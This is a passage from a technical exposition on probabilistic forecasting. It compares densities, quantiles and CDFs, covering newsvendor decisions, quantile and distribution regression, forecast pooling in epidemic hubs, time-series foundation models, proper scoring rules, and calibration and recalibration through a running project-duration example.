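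But Wu and colleagues score outcomes by their distance from a predicted mean, or by how far they lie beyond the predicted 10th or 90th percentile, rather than by density. The project's mean is exactly 14 weeks, so under the first score, a 14-week project would count as the most normal possible. Their bike anomalies were ordinary counts with a large amount added, which suits scores of this kind. The experiment therefore supports calibrating by covariates, but does not test whether outcomes in a gap can be flagged.

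### A strange outcome or a wrong forecast

A 14-week project might be a recording error or a real but unusual outcome. The forecast might also be wrong, for example because suppliers sometimes deliver half the parts on time and the firm's model leaves that out. Evans and Jang use low density-based P-values to check the model rather than the observation.

The firm cannot tell which explanation is right from a single outcome, but repeated outcomes can help. If the forecast is right, the expected number of projects with a highest-density value of 0.0013 or less is 0.26 in 200, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 400. Three such projects, all near 14 weeks, would suggest that the forecast omits a scenario, especially if the records are accurate.

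Recalibration can hide this evidence. If the three projects are among 200 held-out cases, the next 14-week project has a p-value of at least 4/201, or about 0.02, instead of the 1/201 it could have had without them, so a flag with a threshold of 0.01 no longer marks it. This is sensible if the firm only wants to find records unlike its past ones, but the forecast still gives almost no probability to a duration that keeps occurring. To detect this problem, the firm also has to check the original highest-density values.

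## When quantiles or a distribution function serve better

Many forecasters never estimate a density, because the people who use their forecasts need only one or two numbers from the distribution, and they can estimate those directly without modelling the rest. Quantiles and CDFs also represent point masses better than densities do, and are easier for organisations that collect forecasts to store and compare.

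### Decisions that need one number

The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must buy newspapers before knowing the day's demand. Each paper costs €1 and sells for €3, and unsold papers are worthless. Ordering one paper too few therefore costs €2 in lost profit, and ordering one too many costs €1.

Suppose the seller plans to order q papers and considers adding one more. The extra paper sells if demand exceeds q, which has probability 1 − F(q), and otherwise goes to waste. It is worth buying as long as

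2 × (1 − F(q)) > 1 × F(q)

The two sides are equal when F(q) = 2/3, so the seller should order the 2/3 quantile of demand. If a shortage costs c_u per unit and a surplus costs c_o, the same argument gives

q* = Q( c_u / (c_u + c_o) )

If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best order is the 2/3 quantile, which is 109 papers. It would still be 109 if demand had two modes but the same 2/3 quantile.

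The firm in the project example has the same problem when it promises a delivery date. Suppose each week late costs €3,000 and each week early costs €1,000 in storage. The promise with the lowest expected cost, about €7,200, is the 75th percentile, 19.4 weeks. Promising the mean of 14 weeks would cost about €9,600 on average.

These costs are proportional to the pinball loss, an asymmetric absolute error that many quantile models minimise in training. A model trained at the 75% level therefore minimises the firm's actual costs. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting model from Salesforce, cites this as an advantage of quantile forecasts and gives the example of using the 90th percentile for capacity planning.

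Other decisions need only the probability of exceeding one threshold. If running past week 20 triggers a fixed penalty of €20,000 and P(Y > 20) is 0.2, the expected penalty is €20,000 × 0.2 = €4,000. A firm that cares only about expected cost should pay up to that much for insurance against the penalty.

#### When one quantile is not enough

Suppose instead that lateness costs €1,000 times the square of the number of weeks, because customers lose patience, while finishing early still costs €1,000 per week. Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives a condition for the best promise d:

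F(d) = 2 × E[max(Y − d, 0)]

The right-hand side is twice the expected number of weeks late, which depends on the whole upper tail. For the project, the best promise is 19.7 weeks. Suppose the slowest 5% of projects, which take more than 22.3 weeks in the original forecast, all take 40 weeks. Every quantile up to the 95th percentile stays the same, but the best promise moves to 30.5 weeks. If costs were proportional to the delay, the best promise would stay at 19.4 weeks.

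This decision needs the whole distribution but, as with the earlier late penalty of €1,000 a week, not a density. The expected lateness is the area between the CDF and 1 to the right of d:

E[max(Y − d, 0)] = ∫ (1 − F(y)) dy, from d to infinity

A forecaster with many customers whose costs differ also needs the whole distribution, since each customer needs a different quantile.

### Quantile regression and distribution regression

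Statisticians have two main ways to estimate these numbers from covariates without estimating a density. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, models the outcome at a chosen probability level u. Distribution regression models the probability at a chosen threshold y. With one covariate, their usual forms are:

- quantile regression: Q(u|x) = a(u) + b(u)x
- distribution regression: P(Y ≤ y|x) = G(α(y) + β(y)x)

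Here G is a link function, such as the logistic curve, that keeps the probability between 0 and 1. To fit a distribution regression, the analyst records whether each outcome was at most a threshold y, runs an ordinary binary regression on the results, and repeats this for other thresholds. Foresi and Peracchi proposed using several such regressions in 1995. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, extended the idea to a continuous range of thresholds to describe the entire distribution. They show that distribution regression includes the Cox model, a standard method for analysing durations, as a special case.

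*Distributional vs. Quantile Regression* (Koenker, Leorato and Peracchi, 2013) uses income and education to show which questions suit each method. Comparing poverty rates between people with more and less education requires the probability that income is below a threshold, which distribution regression gives directly. Quantile regression instead compares the incomes of people at the same rank within their own education group.

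#### What each method assumes

Linear quantile regression assumes that each quantile changes linearly with the covariates, but it does not require the analyst to know the shape of the distribution. So if a covariate shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape, quantile regression can estimate the size of the shift. Distribution regression can do so only with the correct link function or a good estimate of it. As Koenker and colleagues show, the difference disappears if the only covariate divides cases into two groups, because both methods then reproduce the observed distribution in each group.

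The project is easier to model with distribution regression than with quantile regression. If the chance of punctual parts rises from 65% to 75%, so does the probability of finishing within 14 weeks. But the 70th percentile falls from 17.9 weeks to 11.5 because it moves from one cluster to the other, and a straight line would fit that drop badly.

Point masses cause a similar problem. Median daily rainfall is zero wherever at least half of days are dry, so as humidity rises the median stays at zero and then starts to climb, a pattern that a straight line cannot fit. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that linear quantile regression can fit poorly when the outcome is discrete or has point masses. Distribution regression treats a dry day as the event Y ≤ 0 and estimates its probability with one binary regression.

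The newsvendor's rule also works when the demand distribution has point masses. If a shop sells none of a spare part in 70% of weeks, the 2/3 quantile of weekly demand is zero. If the shop faced the newsvendor's prices and unsold parts became worthless after a week, it should not stock the part.

#### Which method is more precise

Koenker and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of one covariate plus logistic noise. They gave distribution regression the correct link function. With 500 observations and the covariate at the middle of its range, the mean squared error of distribution regression for the median was:

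- 4.3 times that of quantile regression when the covariate explained 90% of the variance
- 1.6 times when it explained 50%
- 1.1 times when it explained 10%

Distribution regression does badly with a strong covariate because the covariate nearly determines which side of any threshold most outcomes fall on, so recording the side adds little information.

Neither method is more precise in general, because the ranking can reverse when the amount of noise varies. In another simulation, the noise was 63% larger wherever the covariate was above 0.4. At the middle of the covariate's range, distribution regression had a third of quantile regression's error for the 30th percentile but 1.2 times its error for the 70th.

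Koenker and colleagues also prove that, in large samples and with correct models, the more precise method for quantiles is also the more precise one for the CDF, by the same ratio. For both methods, the standard errors (SE) are related by

SE of the CDF at y = f(y|x) × SE of the corresponding quantile

A small error in probability therefore becomes a large error in the quantile wherever the density is low, as it is between the project's two peaks. The firm can estimate its chance of finishing within 14 weeks quite accurately from past projects, but it would need far more of them to estimate the 60th percentile well.

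### Crossing quantiles and decreasing CDFs

Both methods fit each level or threshold separately, so their estimates can contradict each other. Let x be the chance that the supplier delivers on time, and suppose the firm estimates the median duration as 20 − 10x weeks and the 80th percentile as 22 − 13x. When x is 0.9, the estimated median is 11.0 weeks and the estimated 80th percentile is 10.3, but an 80th percentile cannot be lower than the median. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross, though possibly outside the range of the data.

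In distribution regression, the corresponding error is a CDF that decreases. The firm might estimate a 60% chance of finishing within 13 weeks and a 59% chance of finishing within 14, which implies a negative probability for the week between. This happens most easily where the true CDF is nearly flat, because a small error there can reverse the order of the estimates. *Semiparametric Distribution Regression with Instruments and Monotonicity* (2022) notes that this can happen in finite samples even when the estimator converges to the true CDF.

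The standard repair is to sort the estimates. In the example, sorting gives a median of 10.3 weeks and an 80th percentile of 11.0. The true values are 10.1 and 11.2, so the sum of squared errors falls from 1.59 to 0.07. This improvement is not a coincidence. If the estimates a and b are in the wrong order, with a > b, and the true quantiles are q₁ < q₂, swapping them reduces the sum of squared errors by

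2(a − b)(q₂ − q₁)

which is always positive. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* proves this kind of result for whole curves: the sorted curve has a smaller estimation error than the original. Sorting works in the same way for a CDF, with the estimated probabilities arranged in increasing order across the thresholds.

Isotonic regression instead replaces estimates that are in the wrong order with their average. Here it would set both quantiles to 10.65 weeks, with a squared error of 0.59. With two estimates, averaging beats sorting only when the true values are less than half as far apart as the estimates. *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2008) compared both methods in simulations of height given age, and neither was always better.

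Sorting makes the estimates consistent with each other, but it doesn't correct a poor model. If straight lines cannot follow the true quantiles, the sorted estimates may still be far from them.

### Formats for sharing forecasts

Forecasters who pool their predictions have to agree on a format. In FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams used to assign probabilities to narrow bins, such as 2.0% to 2.1% for the share of doctor visits that involved influenza-like illness. That was before the COVID-19 pandemic. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which started in 2020, collected quantiles instead, and so did FluSight when it began forecasting hospital admissions in the 2021–22 season. For hospital admissions, both projects used 23 quantile levels from 1% to 99%.

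Bins work well for a percentage with a familiar range, but the organisers have to choose the bins' limits and widths in advance, which is difficult for a new disease. Weekly deaths from COVID-19 ranged from almost none in some states to thousands nationally. Bins narrow enough for a small state would have been far too numerous for the whole country, whereas quantiles at the same 23 probability levels work for both.

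Reporting only quantiles limits how a forecast can be scored. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that earlier challenges used the log score, which requires a full predictive distribution and so can't be used for forecasts in this format. The paper recommends a score based on intervals instead. A list of quantiles can also hide a second peak that narrow bins would show, as the deciles did for the project with the better supplier.

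### Averaging densities or averaging quantiles

The format also affects how people combine forecasts. Suppose one forecaster predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another predicts a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. Averaging their densities or their CDFs gives the same result, an equal mixture with peaks near 0 and 4.

Averaging their quantiles gives a different one. If z(u) is the standard normal quantile, the forecasters' quantiles at level u are z(u) and 4 + z(u), and the average is

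2 + z(u)

This is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Its only peak is at a value that both forecasters considered unlikely.

| | Average of densities | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 1 |
| Peaks | near 0 and 4 | 2 |
| Probability between 1 and 3 | 16% | 68% |

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that averaging quantiles always gives a distribution with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but a lower variance. In their comparison on forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, averaging quantiles performed better, both when the average of probabilities was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

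Averaging quantiles isn't always the better choice, though. Suppose one of the firm's managers is certain that the parts will be on time and another is certain that they will be late. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution with mean 15 weeks and standard deviation 1.5, which puts 82% of the probability between weeks 13 and 17. Averaging their densities puts only 3% there, which makes more sense because the project rarely takes 13 to 17 weeks in either scenario.

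Averaging quantiles is more suitable than averaging densities when forecasters disagree because of random errors in their data or models. If two teams estimate the same quantity from separate small samples, part of the difference between their estimates is noise. Averaging the densities would treat that noise as additional uncertainty about the outcome.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends averaging probabilities when differences between models represent real uncertainty, and averaging quantiles when the differences resemble sampling error. This guidance is most useful for forecasts that nobody can check, such as predictions of what would happen under a policy that a government never adopts.

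A forecaster combining complete distributions can average either their quantiles or their probabilities. If each forecast consists of only 23 quantiles, averaging the quantiles is simple, but averaging probabilities requires assumptions about the distribution between those levels. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined its teams' forecasts at each quantile level, at first with the mean and later with the median, which limits the influence of any one extreme forecast.

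### The move to quantiles in time-series models

Developers of time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and then forecast new ones without retraining, have also moved towards quantiles. Moirai 1.0 predicted the parameters of a mixture of distributions and typically drew 100 samples from it per time step. Moirai 2.0 instead predicts nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9.

Liu and colleagues explain that training a density with the log score can make the predicted variance collapse or explode, and that outliers can destabilise the training. For example, the variance can collapse when a series stays at exactly zero. A normal density centred on zero with standard deviation s has a height of 0.4/s at zero, so the model can keep improving its log score by making s smaller. The pinball loss avoids this problem because it cannot fall below zero.

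The monitoring company Datadog had similar difficulties with the mixture of Student-t distributions in its Toto 1.0 model. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report in *Toto 2.0* that the mixture worked well at the model's original size, but in larger models it became numerically unstable when the network's internal values were large, and diverged when predictions approached zero. Toto 2.0 instead predicts quantiles at the same nine levels as Moirai 2.0 and sorts them to prevent crossing.

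The slope of pinball loss depends on whether a prediction is too high or too low, but not on how far off it is. This limits the effect of outliers but also gives the training algorithm less information about how large a correction to make. Khwaja and colleagues changed their training algorithm partly for this reason.

#### How much the change of output helped

Liu and colleagues tested the change by training a series of intermediate models. Replacing the distribution loss with the quantile loss improved the point forecasts more than the rest of the distribution. It reduced the error of the point forecasts, relative to a simple baseline, from 0.85 to 0.744, the largest improvement from any single step. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of the whole distribution, fell from 0.58 to 0.553. The new training data had already reduced it by more, from 0.647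 to 0.58.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. They trained four new output heads for each of five pretrained models, one each to predict quantiles, a normal distribution, a Student-t distribution and a mixture distribution. On six datasets, the quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar calibration, while the normal heads were less well calibrated and consistently underconfident.

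This suggests that a flexible density can be as well calibrated as a set of quantiles. But the experiment doesn't test Datadog's main stated reason for switching. Adler and colleagues trained the new heads on the internal representations of models that already used quantile outputs, so they did not test whether a large network would train stably with a mixture from the start.

Quantiles also complicate long forecasts. Many models predict a block of future values, add it to the input and then predict the next block, but the input takes only one value per time step, and a quantile model predicts several. Moirai 2.0 continues the forecast separately from each of its nine quantiles, which gives 81 candidate values for each later step, then reduces these to nine. Adler and colleagues found that this made long forecasts overconfident, especially with blocks of only 16 or 32 steps. Continuing from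 random samples of the predicted distribution gave better calibration but can take more computation. To draw samples from a quantile model, they had to interpolate between its quantiles.

#### Tails beyond the outer quantiles

A newsvendor whose shortages cost 19 times as much as surpluses needs the 95th percentile of demand, which a quantile grid from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't contain. The main calibration measure that Adler and colleagues used covers the same nine levels, so a model's errors beyond them would not affect the measure.

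Forecasters can add more quantile levels, as the epidemic hubs did. *Aurora-X* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the level an input to the model, so a user can request any quantile. Training uses levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. Only 1% of these are above 0.99, so the model gets relatively little training on extreme quantiles. It also has no explicit constraint to keep quantiles from crossing.

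A density assigns probability to every part of the tail, but those probabilities can be wrong. *Heads, Not Backbones* (He and Zhang, 2026) compared output heads on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023, but did not test a quantile head. On average, a mixture of four normal distributions improved the CRPS by 3.6% over the baseline, compared with 1.2% for a single normal distribution.

For forecasts one month ahead, the mixture's pinball loss was 8.9% lower than that of a point forecast with normal errors added at the 5% quantile, but 7.2% higher at the 1% quantile. He and Zhang attribute the higher loss to the limited tails of the normal components and suggest combining the mixture with a separate model for extreme values. Such a model could also extend a list of quantiles, because the outermost quantile gives where the tail begins and how much probability it holds.

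## Scoring and calibrating each kind of forecast

In He and Zhang's comparison of S&P 500 forecasts, the mixture of normals improved the CRPS but worsened the pinball loss at the 1% quantile. Scores often rank forecasts differently because each penalises different errors. Some scores require a particular form of forecast.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(P, y) gives a penalty to the forecast P when the outcome is y. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe in. If Q is that distribution and P is any other, then for outcomes Y drawn from Q,

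E[S(Q, Y)] ≤ E[S(P, Y)]

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the firm pays its forecasters in proportion to the density they gave to the actual duration. A forecaster who reports the true distribution receives 0.124 on average. One who leaves out the late scenario and reports N(10, sd 1) receives 0.169 on average, so forecasters can earn more by hiding the risk of delay.

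### Four scores and what they require

With f, F and Q for the forecast's density, CDF and quantile function, and 1{...} equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the main scores are:

- log score: −ln f(y|x)
- CDE loss: ∫ f(t|x)² dt − 2 f(y|x)
- CRPS: ∫ (F(t|x) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt
- pinball loss at level u: (u − 1{y < q}) × (y − q), where q = Q(u|x)

Lower scores are better for all four. The pinball loss is proper only for the quantile being forecast, since it doesn't depend on the rest of the distribution. The other three are strictly proper for suitable classes of distributions.

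Minimising the average log score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. The CDE loss corrects the firm's faulty payment scheme by penalising concentrated densities. It comes from the squared distance between the estimated and true densities, after dropping the term that does not depend on the estimate. Under this loss, the forecaster who leaves out the late scenario has an expected loss of 0.282 − 2 × 0.169 = −0.056, while the honest one has a lower expected loss of −0.124.

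The CRPS also has a form that needs only random draws from the forecast. If X and X′ are two independent draws,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

For a forecast of a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, so the firm can compare point forecasts with full distributions. In the running example, the expected CRPS is 4.80 for a forecast of exactly 14 weeks, 4.30 for a forecast of the median, and 2.78 for the true distribution. *Parametric forecast distributions*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, lists exact formulas for many standard distributions, so the firm can score these without simulation.

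| Score | Required from the forecast | Can it handle a point mass? |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | density at the outcome | only with a density that includes masses |
| CDE loss | whole density | only with a density that includes masses |
| CRPS | whole CDF, all quantiles or random draws | yes |
| Pinball loss | one quantile | yes |

Anyone who applies the log score or CDE loss to a list of quantiles must first convert the list to a density. Izbicki and Rodrigues do this for TabICL by interpolating between its quantiles and differentiating the resulting CDF. The score then depends on the conversion as well as the model.

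Epidemic forecasters often use the interval score, which requires two quantiles. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width u − l plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. The project's 80% interval is 12.3 weeks wide, so any duration inside it scores 12.3. A duration of 23 weeks falls 1.7 weeks outside the interval and scores 12.3 + 10 × 1.7 = 29.3. The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two endpoints.

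#### The CRPS as an average of pinball losses

The CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels u from 0 to 1. When the quantile q at level u lies above the outcome y, its pinball loss is (1 − u)(q − y), so the loss grows by 1 − u for each unit of distance between y and q.

Now fix a threshold t above y and add up the charges there. The quantiles that pass t are those with u > F(t), so the total is

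∫ (1 − u) du from F(t) to 1 = ½ (1 − F(t))²

At a threshold t below y, each quantile below t adds a penalty equal to its level u, and these penalties total ½ F(t)². Integrating the totals over all thresholds gives half the CRPS.

A model trained on the pinball loss at many evenly spaced quantile levels is trained on an approximation of the CRPS. The approximation is weakest in the tails if the levels run only from 0.1 to 0.9.

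### Local and distance-sensitive scores

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the outcome. The CRPS also depends on how far from the outcome the forecast placed the rest of its probability. The CDE loss depends on the density at the outcome and on how concentrated the whole density is, but not on how far the misplaced probability was from the outcome.

The following table compares three forecasts of the project. The second is a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance. The third has peaks of the correct size in the correct places, but their standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.8 weeks instead of 1 and 2.

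| Forecast | Expected log score | Expected CDE loss | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 2.37 | −0.124 | 2.78 |
| One bell curve | 3.05 | −0.045 | 3.02 |
| Two peaks, too narrow | 4.08 | −0.016 | 2.83 |

Replacing the true distribution with the bell curve raises the expected log score by 0.68 and the expected CRPS by 8%. These numbers are not directly comparable. The log score difference means that the true distribution typically gave the outcome about twice the density that the bell curve did (e^0.68 ≈ 2). A percentage change in the log score would be meaningless, because measuring in days instead of weeks adds ln 7 to every log score, which changes the percentage but not the difference.

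A fairer way to compare the scores is by the number of projects the firm would need to tell the two forecasts apart. The true forecast's expected lead exceeds two standard errors after 6 projects with the log score, 14 with the CDE loss and 16 with the CRPS.

The scores also rank the two wrong forecasts differently. The bell curve does better on the log score and CDE loss, while the narrow peaks do much better on the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on the application. If the firm needs the probability of finishing within 12 weeks, the narrow peaks are more useful, because they put it at 60% and the bell curve puts it at 35%, when the true value is 59%. But the narrow peaks greatly understate the uncertainty about the duration within each scenario.

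#### The case for each kind of score

A score that rewards near misses makes sense when larger errors do more harm. If a project takes 20 weeks, a firm that planned for 19 is better off than one that planned for 10, even if both forecasts gave almost no density to 20. The CRPS rewards near misses and has the same units as the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities.

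But rewarding nearby probability has odd effects when the forecast has two peaks. The next table gives scores for individual outcomes.

| Actual duration | Log score, true forecast | Log score, bell curve | CRPS, true forecast | CRPS, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.43 | 2.86 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| 14 weeks | 6.94 | 2.55 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 20 weeks | 2.53 | 3.24 | 3.85 | 3.72 |

The true forecast has a lower CRPS at 14 weeks, where its density is almost zero, than at 20 weeks, where it has a peak, because 14 weeks is closer to most of the forecast's probability. The CRPS is still proper, since outcomes near 14 weeks are too rare to affect the average much. But its value for a single project is a poor measure of how likely that duration was under the forecast, which the log score does measure.

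The log score's main drawback is that it severely penalizes forecasts that give very low density to the actual outcome. If the density is zero, the penalty is infinite, and no later success can offset it. The forecaster who reported only N(10, sd 1) would score 50.9 for one 20-week project, compared with a CRPS of 9.4. One such project raises the average log score over 100 projects by almost 0.5. That single case can decide the ranking, even if the near-zero density results from a software default or a poor tail estimate.

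This severity is useful if rare events matter. Two forecasters who give a disaster chances of one in a thousand and one in a million have almost the same CRPS, but if the disaster happens, their log scores differ by about 6.9. Differences in log score also stay the same if the firm switches from weeks to log weeks, because the ratio of the two densities does not change. Differences in CRPS can change with the scale, so the better forecast on one scale can be the worse one on another.

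#### How each score treats a bumpy density

The choice of score largely determines whether bumps in a density count against it. For a forecast with density f̂ and CDF F̂, the expected penalty beyond that of the true distribution is

- ∫ f ln(f / f̂) dy for the log score
- ∫ (f̂ − f)² dy for the CDE loss
- ∫ (F̂ − F)² dy for the CRPS

Suppose a forecast is the project's true density raised by 50% in the first half of each day and lowered by 50% in the second half. The expected log score rises by about 0.14 and the CDE loss by 0.03, a quarter of its magnitude. The CRPS rises by only about 0.00005, because the errors cancel within each day and barely affect the CDF. A good CRPS is therefore no evidence that a density is free of bumps.

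However, smoothness alone does not improve either of the density-based scores. The rippled density has an expected log score of about 2.51, far better than the smooth bell curve's 3.05.

### Training on one score and evaluating on another

Every strictly proper score has its minimum at the true distribution, so the choice of training score would not matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but it can matter when data is limited. Landsgesell and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RealTabPFN-2.5, a version of TabPFN, on several scores and evaluating each model on all of them.

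Some of their scores belong to a family that replaces the distances in the CRPS with powers of distances:

E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β

With β = 1, this score is the CRPS. With β = 2, it becomes the squared error of the mean and is no longer strictly proper. Larger values of β put more weight on large errors. In an artificial example, one model had an error of 0.1 everywhere and another was exact except for an error of 2 in a fifteenth of the range. The second model ranked higher at β = 0.2, and the first ranked higher at β = 2.

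The model fine-tuned at a given β was often not the best at that β. The model fine-tuned with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value tested, while models trained with larger values did not consistently perform best at those values. Fine-tuning on squared error reduced the root mean squared error by about 1% and produced smaller gains or losses on density-based scores.

Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that training time, model capacity and other settings may interact with the score, but their experiments do not separate these causes. They recommend treating the training score as a setting to tune. However, a later benchmark, *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), describes the effects of fine-tuning on different scores as consistent in direction but often negligible in size.

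### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A score shows which forecast did better, but not what was wrong with the other one. For that, forecasters check calibration, usually with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome:

PIT = F(y|x)

If the forecast is correct and continuous, the PIT is at most u exactly when the outcome is at most Q(u|x), which happens with probability u. A histogram of PIT values over many cases should therefore be flat. A U shape means too many outcomes fall in the tails, so the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide, and a slope means they are consistently too high or too low.

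Coverage is a simpler check: how often does an interval contain the outcome? It can miss errors that the histogram reveals. If the firm used the bell curve for many projects like the running example, its intervals would perform as follows:

| Stated probability of the central interval | Share of outcomes inside |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 95% |

A check of the 80% interval alone would show nothing badly wrong. But the PIT histogram would have two peaks, with 0.6% of the values between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of the 20% expected from a calibrated forecast.

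Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. A common goal is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. *ScoringBench* measures sharpness by the average standard deviation of the forecasts. This measure works poorly for densities with several peaks. For example, the true forecast and the bell curve have the same standard deviation, but the smallest region containing 80% of the probability covers 7.0 weeks for the true forecast and 13.1 weeks for the bell curve.

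#### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose half of the firm's projects use the original supplier, whose parts have a 60% chance of arriving on time, and half use the better one, whose parts have a 90% chance. A forecaster who ignores the supplier and always says 75% will have a flat PIT histogram, because the errors for the two suppliers cancel out. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, warn that a forecast can have a flat PIT histogram even when it ignores its covariates completely.

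*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives a standard example. An outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, and μ itself varies from case to case, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and reports a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Another doesn't know μ and always reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, but the first has an expected log score of 1.42 and the second 1.77, where lower is better.

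Gneiting and Resin separate the two qualities by splitting the average score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is the improvement from telling cases apart, and uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. For the squared error of the mean, both forecasters have a miscalibration of 0 and an uncertainty of 2. The first has a discrimination of 1 and the second has none, so their average squared errors are 1 and 2.

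#### Flat histograms from wrong densities

A flat histogram does not show that the forecasts have the right shape. In another of Gneiting and Resin's examples, the forecaster knows the correct distribution, a normal with mean μ and variance 1, but mixes it half and half with a copy shifted to the right or left. A coin toss decides the direction. If the shift is four units, the histogram is still flat, although every forecast density has two peaks and every true density has one.

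The histogram is nevertheless flat. When the copy is on the right, the PIT is at most u if Y − μ is at most z, where z solves Φ(z) + Φ(z − 4) = 2u. When it is on the left, the cut-off is z − 4. Averaging over the coin toss, the probability of a PIT value of at most u is

½ [Φ(z) + Φ(z − 4)] = u

The log score does reveal the error, since it is on average about 0.63 higher than for the correct forecast.

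These forecasts fail a second check, marginal calibration, which compares the average forecast CDF with the overall distribution of outcomes. But forecasts can pass both checks and still give the wrong probabilities. Gneiting and Resin construct forecasts that divide the outcome's range into three intervals and give them probabilities such as 50%, 25% and 25% when the true ones are 50%, 10% and 40%. The errors cancel across three types of case, so the forecasts pass both checks.

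Real methods can also produce distributions with good coverage but poor shapes. Landsgesell and colleagues tested conformal predictive systems, which use errors on held-out cases to build distributions with guaranteed average coverage. Some versions had low coverage errors at every level across the benchmark datasets. But on artificial data with two branches, none of the versions they tried reproduced the two peaks, while TabPFN did.

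#### Stronger kinds of calibration

Gneiting and Resin describe stricter requirements that compare outcomes only among cases with similar forecasts:

- Threshold calibration: among all projects given a 60% chance of finishing within 12 weeks, 60% do, and likewise for every other probability and threshold.
- Quantile calibration: among all projects with the same stated 90th percentile, 90% finish by then, and likewise for every other level.
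- Auto-calibration: among all projects with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

Auto-calibration implies both a flat PIT histogram and marginal calibration. It also means that users can take the stated means, quantiles and event probabilities at face value, but not the stated standard deviations. For example, the forecaster who knows μ always states a standard deviation of 1, but the outcomes across all cases have a standard deviation of √2 because μ varies.

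Even auto-calibration doesn't require a forecaster to use the available information. The forecaster who always says 75% is auto-calibrated, because every project gets the same forecast and the outcomes follow it. If the firm could find out in advance whether the parts would be late, each project's density would have only one peak, but the old two-peaked forecast would still be auto-calibrated. So calibration alone can't show how many peaks an individual density has.

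### Recalibrating a density

When PIT values are not uniform, forecasters can correct the forecast. Let G(u) be the share of PIT values that are at most u in a set of held-out cases. If 30% of outcomes fall below the stated 20th percentile, then G(0.2) = 0.3, and the corrected probability of falling below that value is 0.3. In general, the new CDF is G(F(y)). By the chain rule, the new density is

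g(F(y)) × f(y)

where g is the slope of G. Recalibration thus multiplies the old density at each point by the height of the PIT histogram there.

Multiplying the original density by g can correct a badly wrong shape. To turn the bell curve into the project's true density, g must be about 4.2 at 10 weeks, 0.012 at 14 weeks and 2.0 at 20 weeks. But recalibration cannot add probability where the original density is zero.

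The new density is also only as smooth as g. If G is the raw share of held-out PIT values at or below each level, it rises in jumps, so the corrected forecast puts all its probability on a finite set of points and has no ordinary density. If G consists of straight lines between ten equally spaced levels, g is a step function and the new density can jump at each of the old forecast's deciles. For the new density to have a continuous slope, both f and g need continuous slopes.

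Noise in g also goes directly into the density. Suppose the firm recalibrates a perfect forecast using 200 held-out projects and a PIT histogram with 20 bins. Each bin should contain 10 projects, but the count is typically off by about 3, so the corrected density will be around 30% too high in some places and 30% too low in others. The corrected CDF will typically be off by no more than 3.5 percentage points. A rough G is therefore acceptable when only the CDF is needed, but it has to be smoothed to produce a density.

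#### Recalibrating each case

A single G cannot help the forecaster who always says 75%. The overall PIT histogram is already flat, so G(u) = u and nothing changes. Dey and colleagues instead estimate a separate correction for each x:

r(u; x) = P(PIT ≤ u | x)

For each held-out case, the method records whether the PIT is at most u at various levels u. It then fits a regression to these outcomes to estimate r(u; x), the probability that the PIT is at most u given x. The suggested regression model is a neural network whose output can only increase with u, so the corrected CDF never decreases. A plot of r against u shows how the forecast is miscalibrated for a given x, and the corrected CDF is r(F(y|x); x), where F is the original forecast CDF.

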